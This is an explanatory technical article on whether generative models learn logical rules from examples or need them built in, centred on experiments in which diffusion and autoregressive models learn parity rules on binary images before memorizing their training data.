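# Whether generative models learn logical rules from data, compared with building the rules in

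## What it means for a generative model to learn a rule

A generative model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that learns a probability distribution from examples and can then draw new samples from it. Language models, image generators and programs that propose new molecules are all generative models. Many of the outputs people want from them must obey exact rules. For example, a Sudoku solution may not repeat a digit in a row, and a carbon atom in an ordinary molecule forms four bonds. In implicit rule learning, a developer trains the model on examples that all obey the rule, without ever stating it, and hopes that the outputs will obey it too. In a neuro-symbolic constraint method, the developer writes the rule down in logic, a grammar or a program and combines it with the network. Researchers disagree about how far learning from examples can go and when a written rule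 is worth adding.

### How training works

Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to bring the model's distribution, $p_\theta$, close to $p_{\text{data}}$, the unknown distribution that the training examples come from. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the data of $\log\,(p_{\text{data}}(x)/p_\theta(x))$. The monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that minimizing this divergence amounts to making the training examples as probable as possible under the model. The divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that occurs in the data, but it can stay small if the model gives probability to outputs that never occur. A model that matches the data perfectly, except that it puts 1% of its probability on rule-breaking outputs, has a divergence of only $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01.

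An autoregressive model produces its output one token at a time, a token being a piece of a word, a digit or some other small unit. At each step the network gives every possible token a score, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step. In training, the network predicts each token of an example from the tokens before it, and the loss for a sequence of length $L$ is

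$$-\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Most large language models generate tokens in a fixed order, so they set the early tokens before producing the later ones that must agree with them.

A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. To train one, a developer takes a clean example, mixes in random noise $\epsilon$ to get a degraded version $x_t$, where a larger $t$ means more noise, and has the network predict the noise. The standard simplified loss, as *Sparse-to-Sparse Training of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives it, is the average squared error of that prediction:

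$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2 .$$

The masked diffusion model, a variant for text and other discrete data, hides tokens instead of adding noise to numbers. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained one called LLaDA by hiding each token of a training text with a probability drawn at random between 0 and 1 and having the network predict the hidden tokens. To write an answer, LLaDA starts with every token hidden, predicts them all at once, hides some again and repeats.

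Neither loss includes a term that represents a rule. If a model's outputs come to follow a rule, it is because training happened to make such outputs probable.

### A rule as a set of outputs

A rule, or constraint, is a condition that each output either satisfies or violates. It therefore splits the possible outputs into a valid set $V$ and an error set $E$. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this same split to analyse the false statements that language models make. The probability that a model obeys the rule is the sum of the probabilities of the valid outputs,

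$$p_\theta(V)=\sum_{x\in V}p_\theta(x),$$

and the error rate is whatever remains. On this definition the wording of a rule is irrelevant. Two formulas that allow the same outputs are the same rule.

The sum usually has too many terms to compute exactly. For example, finding the probability that an autoregressive model ends a sentence with the word "love" requires adding up the probabilities of all sequences with that ending, and *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) puts their number at roughly the size of the vocabulary raised to the length of the sentence. Researchers therefore usually estimate the sum by drawing samples and counting the valid ones, but this can miss rare violations. A thousand samples with no violations are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true error rate of about 0.3%.

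### Why full compliance is hard to reach

Most measures of quality give partial credit for outputs that are nearly right, but a nearly right output still breaks the rule. If a model fills in a 9×9 Sudoku grid and gets each of the 81 cells right with probability 0.99, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole grid is right is $0.99^{81}$, or about 44%. To get 99% of grids right under the same assumption, the model would need about 99.988% accuracy on each cell. Errors in real models tend to cluster, since one wrong digit often leads to another, so a real model with 99% accuracy per cell may get more than 44% of grids right.

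Training alone also cannot bring the probability of a violation to exactly zero. Softmax uses the exponential function, which is never zero, so the model gives some probability to every token at every step, and therefore to every sequence, including those that break the rule. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) makes the same observation about false statements. The probability of a violation may become so small that nobody ever sees one. A sampler that throws out unlikely tokens can remove some violations altogether, but it does so by changing the generation procedure.

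Rules over real numbers can be even harder to learn. *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (2025) reports that standard generative models always failed to learn exact linear equations, in tests that included a constraint on the brightness of images. This is probably because the points that satisfy an equation exactly form a surface with no volume, so a model that spreads its probability smoothly over the whole space has zero probability of landing on that surface. Inequalities allow a wider range of values, but *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (2024) found that some generators of tabular data broke the given constraints in more than 95% of their samples.

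Rules may still be learnable. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors by using a language model as a classifier that accepts an output as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They test the classifier on an even mix of valid outputs and random errors. The model's error rate as a generator is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier, less a correction for how well calibrated the model is and for the size of $V$ relative to $E$. Strangers' birthdays follow no pattern, so the model must often fail both as a classifier and as a generator. Spelling has a pattern, so the classifier can do well and the bound allows a very low error rate. Logical rules are closer to spelling, but the bound offers little reassurance that a model will follow them, because random errors are easy to spot, while a trained model's mistakes are mostly near misses.

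### Validity, novelty, coverage and transfer

Four measures together give a fair picture of what a model has learned. The validity rate is the share of outputs that satisfy the whole rule. Novelty is the share of outputs that are not in the training set. Coverage is how much of the valid set the model can produce, and in what proportions. Transfer is how well the model follows the rule on inputs that differ in kind from the training data, such as larger grids.

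A toy example shows why one test is not enough. Suppose each output is a row of three digits from 1 to 3, and the rule is that no digit repeats. Six of the 27 possible rows are valid: 123, 132, 213, 231, 312 and 321. Suppose the training set contains 123, 231 and 312.

| Model | Validity | Novelty | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a training row at random | 100% | 0% | 3 of 6 |
| Picks any of the 27 rows at random | 22% | 89% | 6 of 6 |
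| Always produces 321 | 100% | 100% | 1 of 6 |
| Picks any of the six valid rows at random | 100% | 50% | 6 of 6 |

The copying model has perfect validity but has learned nothing beyond its examples. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about language models: one that reproduces an error-free training text never errs, and neither does one that outputs "I don't know" for every prompt. Novelty alone is no better as a measure, since random rows score well on it. The ideal model in the last line reaches only 50% novelty, because half of the valid rows were in the training set. A novelty figure therefore needs to be compared with the overlap with the training set that a perfect model would show by chance.

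The table leaves out transfer because it can't be determined from those three numbers. A network could have memorized the six valid rows, which would not help it when the rows grow to four digits. Another network with the same scores might compare each new digit with the earlier ones and so still produce valid rows at that length.

There may also be a trade-off between validity and coverage. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kalavasis and others and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid outputs or miss some valid ones.

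### Why examples do not fix the rule

The three training rows fit the rule that no digit repeats. They also fit a narrower rule, that each digit is followed by the next one round the circle 1, 2, 3, 1. Any set of the 27 possible rows that includes those three is a candidate rule. Each of the other 24 rows may be in or out, so there are $2^{24}$ candidates, almost 17 million.

The training loss favors copying the training rows over learning the intended rule. A model that copies the three training rows gives each a probability of 1/3, for a loss of $\ln 3\approx 1.10$ per row. A model that knows all six valid rows gives each a probability of 1/6, for a higher loss of $\ln 6\approx 1.79$. If a network learns the general rule anyway, the cause is its inductive bias, meaning everything about its architecture, size and training that makes some solutions easier to reach than others. Wang, Shang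 and Sompolinsky (2024) start from this problem in *Diverse capability and scaling of diffusion and auto-regressive models*. They trained diffusion and autoregressive models on the same visual puzzles, and the two had trouble with different types of rule.

More data narrows the choice, and a single example of 132 would rule out the circle. With unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect training, a model of this kind recovers the true distribution (Fisher consistency). But real training sets are finite, and no number of three-digit rows determines the rule for four digits.

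### Where a written rule can enter

A soft constraint encourages compliance, usually through a penalty, but allows violations. A hard constraint holds for every output. *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* (2026) requires samples to satisfy the constraint "almost surely", meaning with probability one. A written rule can be added to a generative system in four places, and where it is added largely determines whether it becomes a soft or a hard constraint.

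Changing the training loss is the mildest of these methods. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction*, add the term $-\log p_\theta(V)$, which grows as the network moves probability onto invalid outputs. Computing the sum inside the logarithm is in general at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Ahmed and colleagues therefore first convert the formula into a circuit of AND and OR gates with a special structure. The computation then takes time proportional to the circuit's size, although in the worst case the circuit is exponentially large. The method also assumes that the network predicts each output variable independently. Without that assumption, even simple constraints can become intractable, as *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) explains.

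If a model chooses each cell of a three-digit row independently and the first can be 1 or 2, the second must be 3 to avoid both, which leaves no legal digit for the third. The loss can therefore reach zero only if the model gives all its probability to a single row. That suits a system that should give one answer, but a generator needs variety. Ahmed and colleagues apply the loss to a generative adversarial network, in which a generator is trained to produce outputs that a second network can't tell from real data. The generator takes random noise as input, so it can give all its probability to a different row on each draw. A masked diffusion model that filled in all three cells in one step would have the same problem, but filling them in over several steps removes it.

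A sampler can also apply a rule during generation. An autoregressive sampler can block each token that would break the rule, so after 1 and 2, the only digit left is 3. In diffusion models, projection moves a partly denoised sample to the nearest point that satisfies the rule. *Chance-constrained Flow Matching for High-Fidelity Constraint-aware Generation* (2025) notes that repeated projection can enforce a hard constraint, whereas penalties in training rarely guarantee one. But projection usually applies the rule for clean samples to samples that are still noisy, which can distort the distribution the model learned. A milder technique, guidance, uses an extra classifier to nudge each step toward compliance. *Improved Constrained Generation by Bridging Pretrained Generative Models* (2026) reviews earlier work reporting that guidance can also distort the distribution when the classifier's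 training data contain the wrong proportion of violations.

The output format is a third place to put the rule. The model could produce a number from 1 to 6, and a fixed table could turn that number into one of the six valid rows. Every output would then be valid, even before training. Such an encoding is hard to find for more complex rules.

Finally, a program can correct the finished output. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) defines repair as using a solver to replace an invalid output with the nearest valid one. A solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula, or proves that none exist. Repair would turn 122 into 123 or 132, each one change away. The result is certain to be valid, though it may not be the row the user needed. Filtering, which discards invalid outputs and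 draws again, preserves the relative probabilities of the valid ones. However, the random model in the table needs an average of 4.5 draws for each valid row, and complex rules can require too many draws to be practical. Correction can also be built into the network. In *Beyond the convexity assumption*, Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025) add a layer that moves each generated table row into the permitted region, even when that region consists of separate pieces. This eliminated all violations.

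### Predictors, generators and mixed cases

Many neuro-symbolic systems are predictors rather than generators. They map an input to a label that must agree with the given knowledge. The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) frames the whole field this way, with examples such as a classifier that must label every shark a fish. In clinical language processing, *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation* (2026) also finds neuro-symbolic methods chiefly in classification and coding. Novelty and coverage mean little for a predictor with one right answer. Predictors have their own kind of failure, the reasoning shortcut, in which the network satisfies the logic but attaches the wrong meaning to its symbols. Some systems are both predictors and generators. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken,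 Minervini and colleagues, 2025) puts a diffusion model inside a predictor so that its symbols can depend on one another.

The distinction between learning a rule and building it in is also unclear. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, reserve the term neuro-symbolic for networks with symbolic parts such as solvers or logical rules. Without any such part, knowledge of a rule can still enter through the training data or the network's design. Training sequences can list a puzzle's cells in the order in which a solver filled them. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) describes a network for logical formulas in which no parameter depends on the number of variables, so one model runs on formulas of any size. Its designers built in the fact that size does not matter, so success on larger formulas is partly due to the design.

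### Origins of the disagreement

The dispute goes back to the 1980s, when Rumelhart and McClelland trained a small network on verbs and their past tenses, as described in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*. Scholars in the field described speakers' behaviour by rules, but Rumelhart and McClelland gave their network none. Such a network made errors like "goed", which children also make, and Rumelhart told the Stanford University News Service in 1993 that the errors came about "just by training the network". Marcus (2003) defended what he called algebraic rules, which are relations between variables, such as "progressive = stem + ing". Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) wrote that after 25 years of argument it was not clear who had won.

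Nie and colleagues argue that the essential properties of large language models come from the general principle of fitting a distribution to data, and they credit Fisher consistency with part of the gains from larger models and more data. Their argument concerns abilities such as following instructions. It gives a reason to expect models to learn rules, but does not show that models will follow them exactly. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, answer that networks compute probabilities and so may always predict something that violates a constraint. They call neuro-symbolic AI a promising "(and perhaps only)" way past such limits, though they concede that a network trained with a rule in its loss function may still break that rule. Part of their case relies on studies from 2025 and earlier in which language models failed at planning and long procedures. Newer models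 are much better at these tasks, but the point about guarantees applies however strong the model is.

*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) takes a position in between. It argues that large pretrained models can now recognize the symbols in an image or a text, while symbolic programs can still reason more reliably, so the remaining problem is choosing the right symbols and program for each task. There are fewer comparisons that might settle the matter than the literature suggests, because researchers often test a new neuro-symbolic method on toy tasks tailored to it, as Delvecchio and colleagues complain. Buleshnyi and colleagues built their task generator to vary the rule and the data separately. They found that some conditions favour enforcing the rule, while in others a network without the rule learns it from examples.

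## Parity rules learned from binary images

A group of bits has even parity if an even number of them are set. Parity suits a test of rule learning because a program can check every output and an experimenter can make the rule harder by enlarging the group. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) trained diffusion and autoregressive models on small images that obey parity rules. They found that the difficulty of the rule mostly determines when a model learns it, while the number of training images mostly determines when the model begins to copy them.

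### The images and the models

Each image has 6×6 pixels, and each pixel is either −1 or +1. The 36 pixels are divided into consecutive groups of $G$ pixels, and every group must contain an even number of −1s, or equivalently, its pixels must multiply to +1. For $G=3$, a group has four valid patterns: +++, +−−, −+− and −−+. To make an image, Wang and colleagues drew a valid pattern at random for each group and joined the groups. A training set contains $N$ different images, 4,096 in the main experiments. The models receive only the images and have to learn the grouping from them.

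Half of the $2^G$ patterns of a group are valid, so there are $2^{36-36/G}$ valid images. For $G=3$ that is about 16.8 million, and the training set contains one in 4,096 of them. The table gives these figures for each group size, with the time the main diffusion model needed to learn the rule from 4,096 images.

| $G$ | Groups per image | Valid patterns per group | Random images that are valid | Steps to learn the rule |
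|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 2 | 1 in 262,144 | about 1,000 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 1 in 4,096 | about 10,000 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 1 in 512 | about 100,000 |
| 6 | 6 | 32 | 1 in 64 | about 100,000, in some runs only |
| 9 | 4 | 256 | 1 in 16 | not learned in 1,000,000 |
| 12 | 3 | 2,048 | 1 in 8 | not learned in 1,000,000 |
| 18 | 2 | 131,072 | 1 in 4 | not learned in 1,000,000 |
| 36 | 1 | about 34 billion | 1 in 2 | not learned in 1,000,000 |

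Random images satisfy the rule more often when the groups are large, because fewer groups need the correct parity. A validity rate of 50%, which is chance level at $G=36$, would be far above chance at $G=2$.

The main diffusion model, DiT-mini, is a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 16.5 million parameters. It treats pixels as real numbers, so it must also learn that their final values should be −1 or +1. It trained for a million steps on batches of 256 images, so it processed each of its 4,096 training images about 62,500 times. The autoregressive model, GPT-mini, produces pixels one at a time. It uses the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has about 22 million parameters, and trained for 100,000 steps.

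### Rule-learning time and memorization time

At intervals during training, Wang and colleagues generated 2,048 images, rounded the pixels to −1 or +1, and counted the valid images and the copies of training images. The rule-learning time, $\tau_{\text{rule}}$, is the first step at which more than 90% of the generated images satisfy the rule in every group. The memorization time, $\tau_{\text{mem}}$, is the first step at which more than 10% of them exactly match a training image. Both rates must stay above their thresholds for several checks in a row. A perfect model would reproduce some training images by chance, about 1.6% of the time at $G=2$ with 4,096 training images, so for the scaling fits the researchers raised the 10% threshold by this share.

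They call the period between the two times the innovation window, when most images are valid and few are copies. If validity passes 90% only after copying has begun, they don't count the rule as learned, since copies of valid images are valid too.

### Why more data can make a harder rule learnable

As the group grows from two to four pixels, each additional pixel makes the rule take about ten times longer to learn. The number of training images has little effect on learning time. At $G=2$ and $G=3$, the learning curves for 1,024 and 65,536 images are indistinguishable, and at $G=4$ and $G=6$, more images delay learning slightly.

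Memorization follows the opposite pattern. It begins after about the same number of steps whatever the rule is, and even when the model never learns the rule, but larger training sets delay it almost in proportion to their size. Across 34 runs each, the best fits were

$$\tau_{\text{mem}}\approx 35\,N^{1.14}\ \text{(DiT-mini)},\qquad \tau_{\text{mem}}\approx 2.1\,N^{0.97}\ \text{(GPT-mini)}.$$

For $N=4{,}096$, the fitted onset of memorization is about 460,000 steps for the diffusion model and about 6,700 for the GPT. The diffusion run that Wang and colleagues examined most closely, at $G=3$, learned the rule between 10,000 and 30,000 steps and began to memorize at about 490,000, close to the fitted value.

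These formulas explain how more data can help with a harder rule. Extra images give the model more time to learn the rule before it starts copying, though they don't make it learn faster. At $G=6$ the diffusion model needs on the order of 100,000 steps to learn the rule. With 1,024 images, memorization starts at about 95,000 steps by the formula, which is about when the model would have learned the rule. With 2,048 images, memorization comes at about 210,000 steps, and the model still failed. With 4,096 images, it comes at 460,000 steps, and the model could learn the rule.

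The effect is less reliable than the formulas suggest. In repeated runs at $G=6$, two of three diffusion models learned the rule from 4,096 images, but only one of three did from 65,536. Three runs are too few to show that the larger set was worse, but other research suggests why it might be. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained transformers to classify bit strings by parity and found that, with a fixed number of training steps, more distinct examples could slow learning enough to lower the final accuracy. This effect shrank but did not vanish when training time grew with the dataset. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) suggests a cause, based on a study of simple grid rules such as Rule 90, which sets each cell to the parity of its two neighbours. A small sample contains accidental correlations between single inputs and the output, which help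 the network start learning, and these correlations fade as the sample grows.

Larger models both learn and memorize sooner, so increasing model size does not necessarily lengthen the time between the two. DiT-B, with about 130 million parameters, learned the easy rules faster than DiT-mini but also failed at $G=9$ and above. DiT-nano, with 2.2 million, hardly memorized anything in a million steps. For $G\geq 9$, any validity the models reached above chance came from copying training images.

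### How the diffusion model changes during training

A diffusion model that minimized its loss perfectly would only ever produce its training images. For a finite training set $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the ideal denoiser turns a noisy image $x$ into a weighted average of the training images,

$$D(x,\sigma)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i\propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

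where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, as Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, set out. When $\sigma$ is large the weights are nearly equal and the result is a blur. As $\sigma$ shrinks, almost all the weight goes to the nearest training image. New images are possible only while the network is still some way from this ideal.

Wang and colleagues tracked the denoising loss on three sets: the training images, valid images held out of training, and random images of −1s and +1s. In their $G=3$ run, the losses separated in two stages.

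1. Up to about 14,000 steps the three losses are the same. The model has learned that pixels are −1 or +1, but it treats valid and invalid images alike.
2. Around the rule-learning time, the loss on both kinds of valid image drops below the loss on random images. The denoiser now moves noisy images toward valid ones, which is a mistake whenever the original was invalid. Training images and held-out valid images still have equal losses, so at this stage the model has no preference for the images it trained on.
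3. Around the memorization time, the loss on training images drops below the loss on held-out valid images.

The final gap appears only at intermediate noise levels, with $\sigma$ between about 0.2 and 2, because of the geometry of the data. Each image is a corner of a 36-dimensional cube. Corners that differ in one pixel are 2 apart, and the nearest valid images, which differ in two pixels, are $2\sqrt2\approx 2.8$ apart. The corner an image came from is obvious when there is very little noise and impossible to identify when there is a great deal, so the model's choice among neighbouring corners matters only in between.

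Dodson and colleagues had tested the importance of medium noise levels on photographs. They trained one diffusion model on 1,000 images and another on 50,000. The first copied training images in 92.2% of its samples, and the second never did. When they replaced the first model's denoiser with the second's at medium noise levels only, the first model's copying fell to 0%. The reverse swap raised the second model's copying to 92.2%. Swaps at high or low noise levels made almost no difference.

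Wang and colleagues mapped the denoiser's behavior around four corners of the cube: a training image, a valid held-out image that differs from it in two pixels, and the two invalid images made by changing only one of those pixels. Each corner has a basin of attraction, the set of noisy points that the denoiser moves toward it. At 14,000 steps, the four basins are about the same size. By 119,000 steps, the basins of the two valid images have grown and are still about equal, while those of the invalid images have shrunk. By 492,000 steps, the training image's basin has expanded into that of the held-out image, so the denoiser turns some noisy versions of the held-out image into the training image.

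When the researchers generated images from the same starting noise throughout training, nearly all the images began to follow the parity rule at about the same time. Later they turned into copies of training images one by one. Before exact copying began, the new images that followed the rule had already moved closer to the training set.

Validity also dips slightly once memorization starts. A sample moving toward a memorized image can pass close to an invalid corner and may get stuck there, because every corner attracts nearby points again as the noise falls. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports a similar temporary fall in valid samples for diffusion models trained on an artificial grammar. As memorization approached, its models also overproduced the most common patterns and underproduced rarer ones. Training for too long can therefore reduce validity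 and coverage as well as novelty.

### How the autoregressive model learns the last bit

Within a group, the first $G-1$ pixels are independent coin flips, so the lowest possible loss on each is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. The last pixel follows from the others, so a model that has learned the rule can reach zero loss there. Wang and colleagues found that when the GPT learned the rule, its loss changed at exactly these last positions.

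At $G=6$ with 4,096 images, memorization appears at all positions after about the eleventh, where the losses on training and held-out images separate. This is probably because the pixels up to that point nearly identify one training image. The first eleven pixels contain ten free bits, which give 1,024 possible beginnings, so only about four training images share each one. After that, a model can lower its loss by memorizing how those images continue.

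GPT-mini learns the rule in fewer steps than DiT-mini but also memorizes much sooner, so its innovation window is shorter. At $G=3$ its share of copies rose to 100% within a few thousand steps, while DiT-mini did not reach that level in 800,000 steps. By the formulas above, with 4,096 images, GPT-mini begins to copy after about 420 passes through the data and DiT-mini after almost 29,000. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because random noise gives the diffusion model a different version of each image every time, whereas the GPT receives the same beginnings.

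Research on text supports the same conclusion. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimated that returns from repeating a dataset fall off after about 500 passes for masked diffusion models, compared with an earlier estimate of about 15 for autoregressive models. The researchers attributed the advantage to random masking, which makes the model predict the same tokens in many different orders.

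Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's parameters small, widened the GPT's window because a moderately strong setting delayed memorization more than it delayed learning the rule. Weight decay had no strong effect on the diffusion model within the range tested.

### Why counting is easier than parity

A rule that links many pixels need not be hard to learn. Wang and colleagues also trained DiT-mini on images in which exactly $K$ of the 36 pixels are +1. This rule involves every pixel, yet the model learned it in about 1,000 steps, as fast as parity with $G=2$, and the value of $K$ made little difference. They explain the contrast by writing each rule as an energy, a function that is lowest on valid images:

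$$E(x)=\tfrac12\sum_i (x_i^2-1)^2+\lambda E_{\text{rule}}(x),\qquad \lambda>0.$$

The first term pulls each pixel toward −1 or +1 and involves only that pixel, which fits the finding that models learn this part first. For the two rules, the second term is

$$E_{\text{parity}}=\tfrac12\sum_{g}\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{G}x_{gj}-1\Big)^2,\qquad E_{\text{count}}=\tfrac12\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{36}x_i-(2K-36)\Big)^2,$$

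where $x_{gj}$ is pixel $j$ of group $g$. The count formula aims for $2K-36$ because $K$ pixels at +1 and the rest at −1 add up to that number.

To generate an image, a diffusion model has to estimate which way to move each pixel. Under the energy model that direction is minus the slope of the energy, and the rule's part of the slope is

$$\frac{\partial E_{\text{parity}}}{\partial x_{gk}}=\Big(\prod_{j}x_{gj}-1\Big)\prod_{j\neq k}x_{gj},\qquad \frac{\partial E_{\text{count}}}{\partial x_k}=\sum_i x_i-(2K-36).$$

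For the count, one sum gives the direction for every pixel. If there are too many +1s, every pixel should move down a little. For parity, the direction for each pixel depends on the product of the others in its group. In the invalid group (+1, +1, −1), the slope for the first pixel is $(-2)\times(-1)=2$, so it should move down toward −1, which would make the group valid. If the second pixel were −1, the group would already be valid and the first pixel should stay where it is. A network that gets a single pixel wrong therefore gets the wrong answer for the rest of the group.

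The same difference appears in the statistics of the images. In a parity group, any $G-1$ pixels are independent, so no correlation among fewer than $G$ pixels reveals the rule. Under the exact-count rule, each +1 makes +1 slightly less likely at the other pixels, and every pair of pixels has a correlation of −1/35 for any $K$. Parity with $G=2$ also appears in pairwise correlations, because it requires the two pixels to be equal. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, found that a diffusion model trained on photographs relied only on pairwise correlations for about the first 1,000 steps. They proved for a very simple denoiser that the number of samples needed grows about linearly with the number of input dimensions for pairwise structure, and at least cubically for isolated fourth-order structure. If the two kinds of structure share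 a common cause, learning the pairwise part can help the model learn the fourth-order part, and a near-linear number of samples is enough.

One of the counting experiments suggests that these correlations matter more than the rule itself. Its rule allows each row of six pixels to contain 0, 2, 4 or 6 pixels at +1. Those are the rows with even parity, so the valid images are the same as for parity at $G=6$ when each group fills a row. Yet Wang and colleagues report that DiT-mini learned all their counting rules within about 1,000 to 10,000 steps, against about 100,000 for parity at $G=6$. This is probably because they drew the examples differently. For the counting rule, they chose the number of +1s first. If all four numbers were equally likely, half of the rows would be a single colour, and two pixels in a row would have a correlation of about 0.47. In the parity data, all 32 valid rows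 are equally likely and the correlation is zero. What a model can learn from examples thus depends on how often each valid output occurs, as well as on which outputs are valid.

### What theory says about learning parity

Computer scientists have long used parity as an example of a problem that needs little data but a lot of computation. In the standard version, the label of a random string of $n$ bits is the parity of $k$ of them, and the learner has to find out which. The GPT faces much the same problem when it predicts the last pixel of a group. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman et al., 2022) explains why the problem is hard for methods that learn from averages over the data, as neural networks do. With $k=6$, a guess that includes only five of the relevant bits predicts the label no better than chance, so the learner gets no sign that it is close. Such methods need on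 the order of $n^k$ noisy measurements, although about $k\log n$ examples contain enough information.

Barak and colleagues also found that ordinary networks get close to this limit in practice. On problems with up to 30 bits, the number of steps grew roughly as a power of $n$ that increased with $k$. Accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then jumped. The parameters moved steadily toward the solution long before the jump, so the networks were not searching at random.

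For the easier rules in the image experiments, the learning time rose about tenfold with each pixel added to a group, and so did the number of possible groups. There are 630 ways to choose two pixels out of 36, 7,140 ways to choose three and 58,905 ways to choose four. There are about 1.9 million ways to choose six, but the model learned the six-pixel rule much sooner than this would predict, perhaps because each group filled exactly one row.

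The calculation cannot explain the failure at $G=36$, where there is only one possible group and so nothing to search for. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) address that case in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proving that networks with one hidden layer, trained by slightly noisy gradient descent, fail on any fixed parity above some minimum size. Their proof does not cover deep transformers, but it would lead one to expect the failure at $G=36$.

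Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, can quickly find parity rules in data without noise, because each rule is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. About 45 random training images would almost always be enough to recover every group exactly, even at $G=9$, where the diffusion model failed after a million steps. But this works only because someone has programmed it to look for parities, and a single wrong pixel in the data can spoil the result.

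Training in phases can also help a network. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), each phase adds one bit to the parity, and the network can reuse its internal result from the previous phase. This did much better than only ordering the data from easy to hard. Wang and colleagues propose a similar method for images, with $G$ increasing during training. In both cases, whoever designs the training has to know something about the rule.

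### Was a rule learned?

For group sizes up to four, and for six in the successful runs, the diffusion model generated mostly valid images that were not in its training set. At $G=6$, the training set contained 4,096 of about a billion valid images. Until memorization began, the model's denoising loss was the same on held-out valid images as on training images. This suggests that the model was not just copying and that it covered the valid set well, because a model that had learned only part of the set should do worse on held-out images.

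Wang and colleagues then looked at single groups and found that, for $G\leq 12$, most of the valid groups the model generated also appeared in the training data. The model made new images by combining known groups in new ways, which they call combinatorial creativity.

This result is limited evidence about the model, because nearly every valid group was already in the training data. At $G=6$, the 4,096 images contain 24,576 groups but only 32 valid patterns, so each pattern occurs about 770 times. Even at $G=12$, more than 99% of the valid patterns should occur at least once, so a model that had learned parity would have had almost no chance to produce a new valid group. New groups become common only at $G=18$ and $G=36$, where the models did not learn the rule.

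The experiments therefore support the claim that the model learned where the groups are, which patterns each may contain, and that the groups vary independently. They do not show whether it computes parity or has in effect stored a list of the 32 valid patterns. Both would give the same outputs for groups of six pixels, so the model has learned the rule if a rule is defined as a set of valid outputs. The difference would matter for transfer to longer groups. One way to distinguish the two would be to leave a few valid patterns out of training and check whether the model still produces them.

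The learning times are evidence against the idea that the model simply collects patterns one at a time. Parity with $G=4$ has only eight patterns per group but took about 100,000 steps to learn, while rows with exactly three of six pixels at +1 have 20 patterns and took about 1,000 steps or fewer.

The results also extend beyond binary pixels. Small Sudoku runs in the same paper showed rule learning followed by memorization. Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky had earlier found that parity-like rules in visual puzzles were hard for diffusion models.

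### Stopping before memorization in other kinds of data

Several groups have found the same order of events in more natural data. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 small photographs of faces. The models produced good faces after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of photographs. They began copying their training photographs after about 300 steps per photograph, or about 300,000 steps for 1,024 photographs and almost 10 million for 32,768. Stopping training between those two points gives new images of good quality. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found that the delay before copying also grew almost linearly with the size of the training set, both for a model of about half a billion parameters trained on photographs and for a masked diffusion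 model trained on text.

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, consider it largely settled that big diffusion models rarely copy their training data because the datasets are so large that training ends before memorization begins. They argue that researchers should now ask what a model learns before it starts to memorize. The parity experiments can answer part of that question because the correct distribution is known.

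It is less clear what determines when memorization occurs. Wang and colleagues suggest that it depends on the number of updates per training example. Marion and Wu's finding that larger batches brought memorization forward in proportion fits that view. But Bonnaire and colleagues found the same linear delay when every step used the whole dataset, so that all images had been used equally often at any given step. Favero and colleagues found that batch size hardly changed the number of steps to memorization in small networks. For deciding when to stop training early, a gap between the training and held-out losses is a better guide than a formula.

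A model that doesn't copy its training images may still not have learned the rule behind them. Favero and colleagues trained two diffusion models on separate sets of 2,048 faces. Before the models began memorizing their training images, they produced nearly identical images from the same noise, so they had learned something common to both sets. However, *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) proves for simple linear models that such agreement can appear before the models recover the main hidden factors behind the data.

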